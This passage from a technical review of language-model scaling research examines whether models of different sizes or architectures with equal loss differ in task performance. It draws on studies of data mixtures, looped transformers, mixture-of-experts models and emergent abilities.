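The areas cover losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte, so an area of 0.22 is an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte and an area of 0.02 is an average gap of 0.01. No model comes close to a loss of zero, so part of each area lies where there are no data. The areas are therefore better for ranking the changes than for estimating the size of a gap. Changing the training text moved the curve about ten times as far as any other change, and even removing duplicate documents from The Pile moved it slightly.

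The result for size agrees with the studies of task scores, but it covers a narrow range of sizes. The largest model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had only about seven times as many parameters as the smallest, and all were small by current standards. Some single tasks also show larger gaps than the averages do. A Llama and a Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that text and nearly equal losses on HellaSwag, but their losses on ARC-Easy were 5.73 and 5.27. This gap may be mostly noise, because the pair trained on The Pile differed by only 0.11 on ARC-Easy, in the other direction.

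A model can also have a low loss on correct answers without scoring well. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, one Mamba model never did better than guessing, although its loss followed the power law closely. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analyzed existing data on how task performance changes with loss and found that a linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely alter the trend.

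### Weight tying and weight decay

One group of published models did not fit the pattern. The team behind the FineWeb collections had trained these 1.7-billion-parameter models to compare training texts. The models lay noticeably off the curves for others with the same architecture and training text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, which means using the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict the next token. Their own models use separate parameters for the two tasks. They did not test this explanation, and the anomaly could also be an effect of size, because the models that deviated are about four times as large as the largest ones trained for the study.

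The finding that optimizer settings barely matter also comes from a limited range of settings. For weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step, Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared strengths of 0.033 and 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* went up to 1.0 and also trained the models further on particular tasks. A 1-billion-parameter model had a validation loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After the further training, the two models with higher losses did noticeably better than the first. Loss can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will respond to later training, and a comparison of that response between models of different size should use the same optimizer settings for both.

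### A lower training loss with worse scores

In the second training stage of NCP-ArchPreview, an 8.9-billion-parameter model from Shanghai, the developers tried three mixtures of training text with the same budget (*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, 2026). Final training loss fell from the first mixture to the second to the third, while scores on most tasks got worse in the same order. This looks at first like a counterexample to any link between loss and ability.

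However, each of these training losses is an average over a different mixture. A mixture with more predictable text gives a lower loss even if the model learns less from it. The developers suspected that the mixtures differed in how well they suited the tasks, and they later measured all three models on the same held-out text, 177,202 worked solutions that another language model wrote to problems in areas such as programming and mathematics.

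| Measure | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Mixture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss, each on its own mixture | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Loss on held-out programming solutions | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| HumanEval score (programming) | 45.6% | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| Loss on held-out competition mathematics | 0.574 | 0.595 | 0.608 |
| MATH-500 score (mathematics) | 43.7% | 41.7% | 37.2% |
| HellaSwag score | 66.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% |

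On the shared text, the model with the lowest loss also had the highest scores in programming, mathematics, science and logical reasoning. So the conflict came from comparing losses on different texts. This is weak evidence that held-out loss predicts scores in general, because two orderings of three models agree by chance one time in six, and the developers chose the held-out problems to match the tasks. On HellaSwag, lower loss went with lower scores, and the developers got a better match by measuring how strongly each model preferred the correct continuation to the best wrong one.

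Using the same text for both models doesn't always resolve the conflict. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* also compares the finished model with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with a more conventional architecture, after both had trained on the same second-stage text. NCP-ArchPreview predicted the reference solutions to HumanEval better, at 0.339 bits per byte against 0.362, but solved fewer of the problems, 45.6% against 49.3%. Chance may account for part of that gap in scores, because HumanEval has only 164 problems. On the math problems of GSM8K, NCP-ArchPreview predicted the reference solutions worse, at 0.381 against 0.356, but solved more, 83.0% against 79.7%. The two models differ in architecture, so this is a poor test of size, but a lower loss on the reference solutions still does not guarantee a better score.

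### Giving some tokens more weight

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, measured the losses of more than 50 open models, calculated per character to allow for different tokenizers. Models with the same loss often had quite different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. The plots cannot show why, because the models came from several developers, differed in training text and size, and in some cases had received further training as chatbots. Ge and colleagues also trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same sources and got different scores on some tasks, but they matched those models by compute instead of loss.

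Because an average can hide differences on the tokens that matter for a task, their remedy is to give each token a weight w:

C = −(1/n) × Σ w × ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of characters in the text. A second formula turns C into a predicted score:

S = γ + (1 − γ) ÷ (1 + exp(−a(C − b)))

The constant γ is the score expected from guessing, and a and b are fitted. A 1.8-billion-parameter language model produces the weights. The method alternates between fitting a and b to a set of models' known scores and adjusting the weights to reduce the remaining error. The whole procedure used only 550 text examples, mostly from the tasks themselves. On a puzzle about people swapping balls, the largest weights went to tokens that a model can predict only by keeping track of who has which ball.

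Ge and colleagues then predicted the scores of larger models not used in the fitting. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Task | Error using average loss | Error using weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| BBH | 24.1 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K | 27.3 | 7.9 |
| C-Eval | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5.6 | 6.7 |

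Weighting helped a great deal on every task except HellaSwag, where the plain average did slightly better. The comparison may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because most of the larger models were related to smaller models used for fitting. The weights could partly reflect differences between developers' models.

A more basic problem is that the weighted loss can hide an effect of model size. The fitting procedure chooses weights so that models with equal weighted loss get equal scores. If larger models had an advantage that the plain average missed, the weights could compensate for it, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that size had no effect. A test of whether size matters would therefore have to fit the weights on models of one size and check them on models of another.

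### Repeated and leaked text

Training loss is a poor stand-in for validation loss when a model sees the same passages many times. In experiments from *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), training loss kept falling with every pass through the text. Validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, as the models increasingly memorized their training text. Larger models reached the minimum in fewer passes.

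*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measured how much repetition raises loss by taking the observed loss and subtracting the loss that the usual scaling law predicts for the same number of fresh tokens. This difference grew more than proportionally with the ratio of model size to unique text. After the same number of passes over the same text, training loss therefore exaggerates the quality of a large model more than that of a small one, so it would be a particularly bad choice for comparing models of different sizes.

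When models train on repeated text, a scaling law is no substitute for measuring validation loss. The formula in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* implies that more passes over the text never raise the loss. But in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), 300-million-parameter models were trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens, and their loss eventually rose. The paper also notes that the earlier fit left out most of the runs where this happened. Measured validation loss does seem to remain comparable under repetition, since Qin and colleagues' runs stayed on a shared curve however often they repeated their text.

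Validation loss is only useful if the validation text is new to the model. Most collections of web pages draw on the same public crawl, so a page held out of one collection may well appear in another. If 5% of a validation text leaked into a model's training text, and this lowered the model's loss on the leaked part by 1 nat, its measured loss would drop by 0.05 nats. The 7-billion-parameter model in the worked example would get the same drop from training on 84 billion tokens instead of 47 billion.

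Leaked task questions cause the opposite problem. They raise a model's score but hardly change its average loss, so the model seems unusually capable for its loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test the effect of either kind of contamination, which could differ between sizes if larger models memorize more.

### Unfinished runs and smoothed curves

Researchers usually match a small model at the end of training with an early checkpoint of a large model that has the same loss. The large model's learning rate has not yet come down at that checkpoint, so its loss is higher than it would be after a finished run on the same text. The comparison therefore overstates how many tokens the large model needs to reach that loss. If lowering the learning rate would have cut the loss by 0.02 nats, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter model would appear to need about a quarter more tokens than it does.

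An unfinished learning-rate schedule seems to affect task scores at a given loss less. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used unfinished checkpoints because training thousands of separate models was not feasible. They found the same curve whether the schedule lowered the learning rate gradually throughout training or held it steady until near the end. This agrees with the finished runs of Du and colleagues. Stopping a schedule early therefore appears to move a model back along the same curve.

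There may still be an exception very early in training. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) compares checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters around the point where the loss stops falling steeply. At equal loss, checkpoints of the smaller model from after this slowdown typically scored higher than checkpoints of the larger model from before or during it. The paper suggests that reductions in loss after the slowdown improve task performance more than equal reductions before it.

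This resembles the low early scores of the largest LLaMA model, which Du and colleagues tentatively attribute to smoothed loss curves. Smoothing replaces each loss with an average over nearby steps. While the loss is falling, an average over past steps is higher than the current loss. Under the refitted scaling law, averaging over the last 5 billion tokens adds about 0.06 nats to the loss after 10 billion tokens of training, but less than 0.001 after 200 billion.

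Smoothing that plotted the loss too high would have hidden the exception, because it would have made the LLaMA model's scores look good for their loss, and they looked bad. Smoothing the score curves could have created the exception, because an average over past steps is too low while scores are rising. The OLMo result makes it more likely that the LLaMA exception was at least partly real.

### Conditions for a valid comparison

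A comparison of two sizes at equal loss is valid under the following conditions.

- Both models trained on the same text in the same proportions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no other change that moved the curve nearly as far.
- Both losses come from the same held-out text. Training losses on different mixtures put the three NCP-ArchPreview models in the wrong order for most tasks, and repeated text makes training loss misleading even when the mixture is the same.
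- The held-out text resembles the tasks. A comparison that includes programming needs a separate loss on code, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that better prediction of web pages did little for code.
- Neither the held-out text nor the task questions appear in the training text of either model.
- Both models use the same tokenizer. Where that is impossible, bits per byte is an acceptable substitute, since changing the tokenizer then shifted the curves very little.
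- Architecture and optimizer settings match, including weight tying and weight decay. If the models will receive further training, the comparison should include their scores afterwards.
- Each loss is a direct measurement of the checkpoint that took the tests, not a reading from a smoothed curve. For claims about training cost, both runs should also have finished their learning-rate schedules.
- The larger model is past the early, steep part of its loss curve, where the exceptions in OLMo and LLaMA both occurred. As with OPT, this limits how far apart in size the two models can be.

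## When models with equal loss differ in capability

Models can have equal loss on the same text and still differ in what they can do. In most known cases, the models differ in architecture or training procedure, and the largest gaps are in mathematics and in finding information in a prompt. Scores on common-sense questions follow loss closely in almost all cases. The clearest effect of size alone appears in small models trained on artificial languages.

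### Why equal loss can hide a difference

Loss is an average over all tokens, so a rare kind of token has little influence on it. Suppose 95% of the tokens in a text are routine, and predicting the other 5% requires an inference from earlier in the passage, such as adding up several prices. Two models could then reach the same loss as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on routine tokens (95% of the text) | 2.10 | 2.05 |
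| Loss on inference tokens (5% of the text) | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Average loss | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Typical probability of the correct routine token | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Typical probability of the correct inference token | 0.61 | 0.23 |

Model B predicts routine tokens slightly better than model A and inference tokens much worse. If an answer consists of two inference tokens, model A assigns it a probability of about 0.37 and model B about 0.06.

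The rarer the token type, the larger the difference that the average can hide. If rare tokens make up a share q of the text and two models have the same loss, then

gap on rare tokens = ((1 − q) ÷ q) × gap on common tokens

with the two gaps in opposite directions. When q is 5%, the factor is 19, so an advantage of 0.05 nats on routine tokens balances a deficit of 0.95 nats on inferences. When q is 1%, the factor is 99.

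Training only lowers the average loss, and two models with equal loss are equally good by that measure. Which one a training run produces depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture or training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. According to *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024), a model can reach the same loss by memorizing pieces of text or by getting better at reasoning. Models of different size that share a recipe probably have similar biases, which would explain why Xia and colleagues found that OPT models make such similar predictions on individual tokens.

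Models can also differ when all their predictions are the same. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer converts the representation into probabilities. Many representations can produce the same probabilities. Differences in representation don't affect a test that uses only the models' probabilities on text where they agree. They can affect results after fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a task, or with a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a single linear layer to predict the answer from its representations.

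### Equal loss on artificial languages

Nobody knows the exact irreducible loss of natural text, so when two models have equal loss on it, it is hard to tell whether this is because both are close to that minimum. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* by generating text from sources whose lowest possible loss they could calculate.

The training text came from three sources. One was a random grammar, which builds sentences by repeatedly splitting symbols into pairs. Another was a hidden Markov model, which moves at random through hidden states and produces a word in each. The third, which gave more realistic text, was the 125-million-parameter OPT model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The models being trained learned to predict a missing word from the words on both sides, so loss here is an average over the missing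 words.

| Source of text | Lowest possible loss | Task for the linear probe | Gain from larger models at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grammar | 3.196 | Identify the symbol that produced part of a sentence | 6.9 percentage points |
| Hidden Markov model | 3.758 | Identify the hidden state at one position | 4.5 percentage points |
| OPT | 1.865 | Decide whether a sentence answers a question | 2.0 percentage points |

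The paper gives these gains as percentages, but they must be percentage points, because it also describes a fall in accuracy from 55.7% to 50.2% as 5.5%.

Liu and colleagues obtained models with nearly the same loss but different task accuracy by increasing model size, by continuing to train after the loss had leveled off, and by changing the training algorithm. With continued training, accuracy rose by a further 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 points on the hidden Markov model. To change the algorithm, they added an objective to the training of a 235-million-parameter transformer, deliberately making its representations less useful for the tasks.

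| Model of the grammar | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is an imaginary model whose representation of each word is the list of correct probabilities. It predicts perfectly and so has the best loss, but the probe had the worst accuracy when using its representations. Small remaining differences in loss therefore cannot explain the results.

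The gain is also easier to attribute to size than in most equal-loss comparisons, where the larger model has usually trained on less text. Here every model trained for more than 30,000 steps, until its loss stopped improving, so the larger models did not have to stop early to match the loss of the smaller ones.

### Flatness as an explanation

Liu and colleagues suggest that training tends towards "flat" solutions, and that flat solutions work better on new tasks. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They measure this with the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H), which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. If one adds random noise of variance σ² to every parameter of a model at its minimum loss, then

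expected rise in loss ≈ ½ σ² Tr(H)

so a smaller trace means a flatter solution.

Because text is unpredictable, training can keep changing a model after it reaches its minimum loss. Each new batch of examples pushes the parameters randomly, even if the model is perfect. These pushes are strongest in the directions where the loss rises most steeply. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a simple training algorithm with a small learning rate, the pushes slowly move the parameters towards flatter solutions with the same loss. The number of steps this takes grows with the inverse square of the learning rate.

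The argument extends to model size. One can copy a small network's parameters into a large network so that the large one computes the same function. The large network's possible solutions therefore include all of the small one's, along with others that may be flatter.

The measurements fit this account. On another grammar task, the transformer trained with the harmful objective had a trace of 19.34 and an accuracy of 50.2%, compared with 8.01 and 55.7% for standard training. Among models of increasing size with nearly equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose. These results show only a correlation between trace and accuracy. The theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a more complicated algorithm. The proof that the flattest solution transfers best is for a one-layer transformer trained on strings of brackets.

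The effect may also be much weaker in ordinary language models. Liu and colleagues found it most clearly when loss was close to its minimum, which they note is computationally difficult to reach on real, large-scale text. Their 235-million-parameter transformer was only 0.008 nats above the minimum, while by the refitted scaling law, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens is 0.44 nats above its irreducible loss. The results show that size can matter at equal loss, but they don't contradict Xia and colleagues or Du and colleagues, who tested models far from the minimum and used prompts rather than probes.

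### Models that grow during training

Researchers can look for such differences on natural text by plotting task score against validation loss throughout training, as Xia and colleagues did, but with one curve per training method instead of one per model size. If the curves coincide, the methods differ only in how quickly they lower the loss. If one curve lies above the other, models trained with that method score higher at equal loss.

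*On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) includes such plots for a training method called MIDAS. MIDAS starts with a model that has few layers and adds more in stages, each time copying a block of layers from the middle and inserting the copy beside the original. The finished model has the same architecture and size as one trained normally. Because the model is smaller for part of training, it can reach almost the same loss in less time.

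The tests measured recall and reasoning separately. Closed-book questions provide no source for the facts they test, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the curves almost coincided on closed-book questions, but the MIDAS curve was clearly higher on open-book questions and math word problems. The finished models showed the same pattern at three sizes.

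| Model size | Training | Validation loss | Closed-book questions | Open-book questions | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Standard | 1.996 | 13.2% | 33.3% | 23.5% |
| 1 billion | MIDAS | 2.009 | 11.7% | 36.3% | 29.0% |
| 2 billion | Standard | 1.926 | 15.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% |
| 2 billion | MIDAS | 1.929 | 15.7% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| 8 billion | Standard | 1.841 | 21.1% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
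| 8 billion | MIDAS | 1.844 | 21.8% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

In the 1-billion-parameter experiment, both training methods used the same 500 billion tokens in the same order. Five versions of MIDAS all beat standard training on math word problems, scoring from 27.0% to 33.3%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, although its exact size is uncertain. An older method that grew the model by copying its last layers gave no improvement in math, so growing the model is not enough by itself.

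It is less clear that MIDAS improves reasoning in general. The gain on open-book questions shrank from 3.0 points at 1 billion parameters to 0.4 at 8 billion. In math, the models had an external calculator, and without it the gains were 7.1 points at 2 billion parameters and 5.6 at 8 billion. On GSM8K's harder problems, MIDAS and the baseline scored almost the same when prompted without a calculator. After fine-tuning, MIDAS scored 10.4% against the baseline's 5.3% at 2 billion parameters, and 15.2% against 12.3% at 8 billion.

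### Using the same layers more than once

The layers of a MIDAS model stay similar to one another throughout training, as if the model were applying one set of layers repeatedly. This similarity led Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues to study looped transformers, which pass text through the same block of layers several times, in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2024). Looping adds computation without adding parameters.

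Every model was trained on 250 billion tokens of The Pile. Several looped and ordinary models happened to finish with nearly equal losses, which allows two comparisons between models whose losses differ by less than 0.005 nats. The last column covers simple artificial problems, such as following a chain of variables that refer to one another.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layers of computation | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Math word problems | Artificial reasoning |
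|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 8 layers, used 3 times | 8 | 24 | 8.19 | 8.5% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 55.3% |
| Ordinary | 8 | 8 | 8.75 | 6.3% | 22.7% | 17.1% | 33.0% |
| 4 layers, used 6 times | 4 | 24 | 8.79 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

The looped model in each pair has fewer parameters but does more computation per token. It scores almost the same as the ordinary model on closed-book tasks and higher on the other tasks. The paper's plots of score against loss show the same pattern, but their closed-book lines coincide only when extended beyond the measured points. Comparing the pairs of finished models doesn't require that extrapolation.

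In a further experiment, Saunshi and colleagues kept the number of parameters and the amount of computation fixed, but added a training penalty that made successive blocks of an ordinary 24-layer model more alike. In the best version, perplexity fell only from 7.40 to 7.38, while the math score rose from 29.3% to 36.4%. Four other versions gained between 1.7 and 3.5 points, so the typical benefit is probably smaller than the best result.

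These results suggest that some problems require many steps of computation but not many parameters. On artificial school math problems, a single layer used eight times got 73.2% right, the same as an ordinary eight-layer model, while a single layer used once got 24.5%. Depth may also matter at equal loss in ordinary transformers. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Tay and colleagues that a narrow, deep transformer did better than a wide, shallow one with the same loss. It is still not known why training on ordinary text gives looped models an advantage in reasoning.

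### Mixture-of-experts models

Many current language models are mixture-of-experts models, which have two sizes: total parameters and active parameters. These models contain groups of alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameters include every expert. The active parameters are those that process a given token, and they determine the computation per token. In a conventional, or dense, model, all parameters are active.

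Sparsity is the share of experts that are inactive. If a layer has 64 experts and uses 2 for each token, its sparsity is 1 − 2/64, or about 97%. Adding more experts while still using 2 increases the total parameters without increasing the active ones. Whether size matters at equal loss is therefore a separate question for total parameters and for active parameters.

Three studies have examined how sparsity affects scores at equal loss.

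- **Mixture-of-experts against dense models.** Jelassi and colleagues trained both types on about 65 billion tokens and compared models with equal validation perplexity.
- **Different degrees of sparsity.** Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, compared training loss with errors on several categories of tasks. Each prompt included a few solved examples.
- **Different numbers of experts, including how many are active.** Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, using 2 to 16 for each token. Each model trained on 125 billion tokens.

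| Study | Scores about the same at equal loss | Scores different at equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Common sense and mathematics | Factual recall, where mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models |
| Abnar and colleagues | Language understanding, common sense and factual recall | Reading comprehension, where sparser models did worse |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Factual recall and common sense | Math word problems, where models with less active computation did worse |

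In all three studies, sparse models do relatively better on recall than on reasoning. The studies differ on whether this appears as an advantage in recall or a disadvantage in reasoning.

Experiments on artificial tasks support the distinction. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to memorize phone books and found that the number of entries a model could learn depended on its total parameters. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters memorized more than a dense model with ten times as many. But adding experts helped little when the task was to find the shortest path through a graph, where performance depended mainly on active parameters.

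Abnar and colleagues suggest that sparse models do worse at reading comprehension because they use less computation when answering. They found that asking models to write out intermediate steps helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. This fits their explanation, which they say needs further testing.

When Nakamura and colleagues added experts without changing the number used per token, training and validation loss kept falling. But beyond a certain number of experts, the models got worse at predicting the correct solutions to GSM8K problems, and their accuracy could also fall. Further training on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, or choosing the most common of 128 answers, improved the scores but didn't remove this decline. In separate experiments with mostly Python training text, highly sparse models could also have a lower loss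 yet write fewer working programs.

Active computation may not be the only cause of these differences in capability. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls as either total or active parameters increase, so if two models have equal loss, the one with more active parameters usually has fewer total parameters and more training tokens per total parameter. Nakamura and colleagues found that math performance peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter, so the difference in this ratio could also affect capability. When they compared models with the same ratio, those with more active experts still did better, but these models did not have equal loss.

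Part of the disagreement over math may come from measuring loss on different kinds of text. For their math tests, Jelassi and colleagues trained separate models mainly on mathematical text and measured perplexity on similar text, so models with equal loss were equally good at predicting mathematics. Only about a quarter of Nakamura and colleagues' training text came from math collections, so two of their models could have equal average losses but unequal losses on mathematics.

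The disagreement about factual recall is harder to resolve. Jelassi and colleagues included the training portions of the test datasets in their training text, which could have given an extra advantage to models that memorize well. They also compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, whereas Nakamura and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with each other. No experiment has tested either explanation directly.

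### Skills that standard benchmarks miss

Equal scores on common benchmarks don't prove that two models have the same abilities. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens each. Some were transformers, which use attention to access all the earlier tokens. The others were linear models such as Mamba2, which keep only a fixed-size running summary of those tokens.

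Allen-Zhu also tested Canon layers, small additions that mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. In earlier experiments with 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, most differences between architectures were too small to distinguish from random variation. In the longer runs, Canon layers raised transformers' average score on 13 standard benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Allen-Zhu cannot tell whether the additional text or its higher quality made the difference large enough to detect.

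Most of the linear models matched or beat the ordinary transformers on the same average but were unreliable at finding a fact in the prompt. When a person's birth year appeared somewhere in 500 tokens of text, every linear model was worse at retrieving it than transformers of the same size.

Some of the study's models had almost the same perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, although the study was not designed to compare models at equal loss. GLA5 and GDN2 are linear models. JRT is a group of tests that mostly require reading a supplied passage, and BabiLong consists of questions about facts scattered through a longer text.

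| Model | WikiText perplexity | 13 standard benchmarks | JRT | BabiLong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 3 billion | 11.45 | 62.3% | 58.1% | 42.4% |
| GLA5, 3 billion | 11.47 | 63.0% | 55.4% | 41.3% |
| Transformer with Canon, 8 billion | 9.19 | 67.7% | 64.8% | 55.3% |
| GDN2 with Canon, 8 billion | 9.20 | 68.2% | 62.1% | 44.8% |

At nearly equal perplexity, the linear models score slightly higher on standard benchmarks and lower on reading from a passage. Each number is the best result from two or three learning rates, so the perplexity and scores in a row may come from different runs. The BabiLong gap is inconsistent, since Mamba2 at 1.3 billion parameters scored one point higher than a transformer with almost the same perplexity. The transformers lead on JRT at all three sizes.

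This would follow from the averaging argument if few tokens in ordinary text depend on retrieving a particular fact from far back in the context. A model could then be bad at retrieval but reach the same loss by predicting other tokens slightly better.

Some tests are too hard to reveal differences between models. Allen-Zhu gave models three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. None of the models did reliably better, although the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. Equal scores at chance level don't show whether models are equally capable, and the same is true of the scores in Du and colleagues' experiments when loss was above the threshold.

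### How much architecture matters at equal loss

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that switching between Llama, GPT and Mamba hardly changed the relation between loss on general text and loss on correct answers. This seems to conflict with the findings above, but most of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

The studies used different tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used tests such as HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC and MMLU, which mainly involve knowledge and common sense. The studies of MIDAS, looping and mixture-of-experts models also found that common-sense or recall scores usually followed loss. Scores departed more from this pattern in mathematics and reading comprehension, and short multiple-choice questions provide little evidence about those abilities.

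The measures also differed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how well models predicted given answers, and found an average gap between architectures of only about 0.01 bits per byte. Over a 300-byte solution, that gap adds up to 3 bits, which makes one model eight times as likely as the other to produce that exact solution. A small gap in loss therefore doesn't guarantee similar scores, though the eightfold difference doesn't translate directly into accuracy, because a problem can have many correct solutions.

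Scale may matter as well. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were too small to do well on math word problems. Allen-Zhu found differences between larger models only after much longer training. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues also included some larger published models, so scale cannot be the whole explanation. They varied architecture less widely too, since none of their own models were looped or mixtures of experts.

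Nakamura and colleagues also compared loss on general text with loss on correct answers, and on GSM8K they found that the relation changed with the number of active parameters. This conflicts with the claim that architecture barely affects the relation. The claim holds well for conventional architectures on knowledge and common-sense questions, but not for mixture-of-experts models on math.

Du and colleagues found no visible difference on GSM8K between their three large dense models at equal loss. This is puzzling because a larger dense model uses more computation per token, and the looped and mixture-of-experts results suggest that this should help with math.

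The larger model trained on less text, which may have offset the benefit of its extra computation if too few tokens per parameter harm mathematical ability, as Nakamura and colleagues found for sparse models. The looped models don't have this problem, because they had fewer parameters than the ordinary models with equal loss and trained on the same amount of text. In both pairs of looped and ordinary models, the model that used more computation was better at math.

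## How much task score a drop in loss buys

Even if models of every size share one curve of score against loss, equal drops in loss don't bring equal gains in score. Two models with equal loss have the same score, whatever the curve's shape. But two models that each lower their loss by 0.1 nats usually start from different points on the curve, and the one on the steeper part gains more.

### Predicting a score in two steps

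Before paying to train a large model, developers want to know how well it will perform. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional two-step method. Researchers train a series of smaller models and fit one curve relating compute to loss and another relating loss to task score. They then use the first curve to predict the large model's loss and the second to convert that loss into a predicted score.

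The second curve is usually S-shaped, because a score can't fall much below chance or rise above 100%:

S = γ + (1 − γ) ÷ (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

γ is the score expected from guessing, as in the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to their token-weighted loss. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between γ and 100%, and k sets the steepness.

The loss in this formula is often measured on the correct answers to the task's questions rather than on general text. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that Meta used such a loss to forecast the scores of its Llama 3 models. They compared several measures on their own models, including loss on held-out text and the Brier score, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted accuracy about equally well with each.

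### A worked example

Suppose that scores on a multiple-choice test with four options follow this made-up curve:

score = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + exp(10(L − 2.0)))

The 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens has a loss of 2.26 and would score 30% on this curve. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens has a loss of 2.08 and would score 48%. The next table shows how much a 0.1-nat drop in loss changes the score at three points on the curve.

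| Loss before | Loss after | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 2.30 | 26.3% | 28.6% | About 2 |
| 2.05 | 1.95 | 53.3% | 71.7% | About 18 |
| 1.70 | 1.60 | 96.4% | 98.7% | About 2 |

If a new training method lowers every model's loss by 0.1 nats, a small model that starts at 2.40 gains 2 points and a large one that starts at 2.05 gains 18. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the method works much better on large models. Equal score gains can mislead too, because a gain of 5 points takes a drop of 0.16 nats from a loss of 2.40 but only 0.03 nats from 2.05. Comparing score gains between a small and a large model therefore requires knowing the curve that relates score to loss.

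The slope of the curve depends on the current score:

dS/dL = −k(S − γ)(1 − S) ÷ (1 − γ)

The curve relating task score to loss is steepest halfway between chance and 100%, where a 0.01-nat change in loss moves the score by 1.9 points. At a loss of 2.40, the same change moves it by 0.13 points. If a forecast of the loss is wrong by 0.02 nats, the predicted score will be wrong by almost 4 points at the steepest part of the curve.

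On the flat part of the curve, a test can fail to detect real progress. The small model's entire gain is about one standard error on a test of 500 questions.

### Do sudden gains come from the metric?

On some tasks, small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called such abilities emergent. It considered whether a model's loss on the answers might improve while its score is still at chance, but counted these tasks as emergent anyway because the loss didn't straightforwardly predict when the score would rise.

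Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has K tokens, and a model has a loss of ℓ on each. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

probability that the whole answer is correct = exp(−ℓ)^K = exp(−Kℓ)

The table applies this formula to losses that fall in equal steps.

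| Loss per answer token | One-token answer correct | Five-token answer correct | Ten-token answer correct | Average wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8.2% | 0.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 5.0% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.5 |

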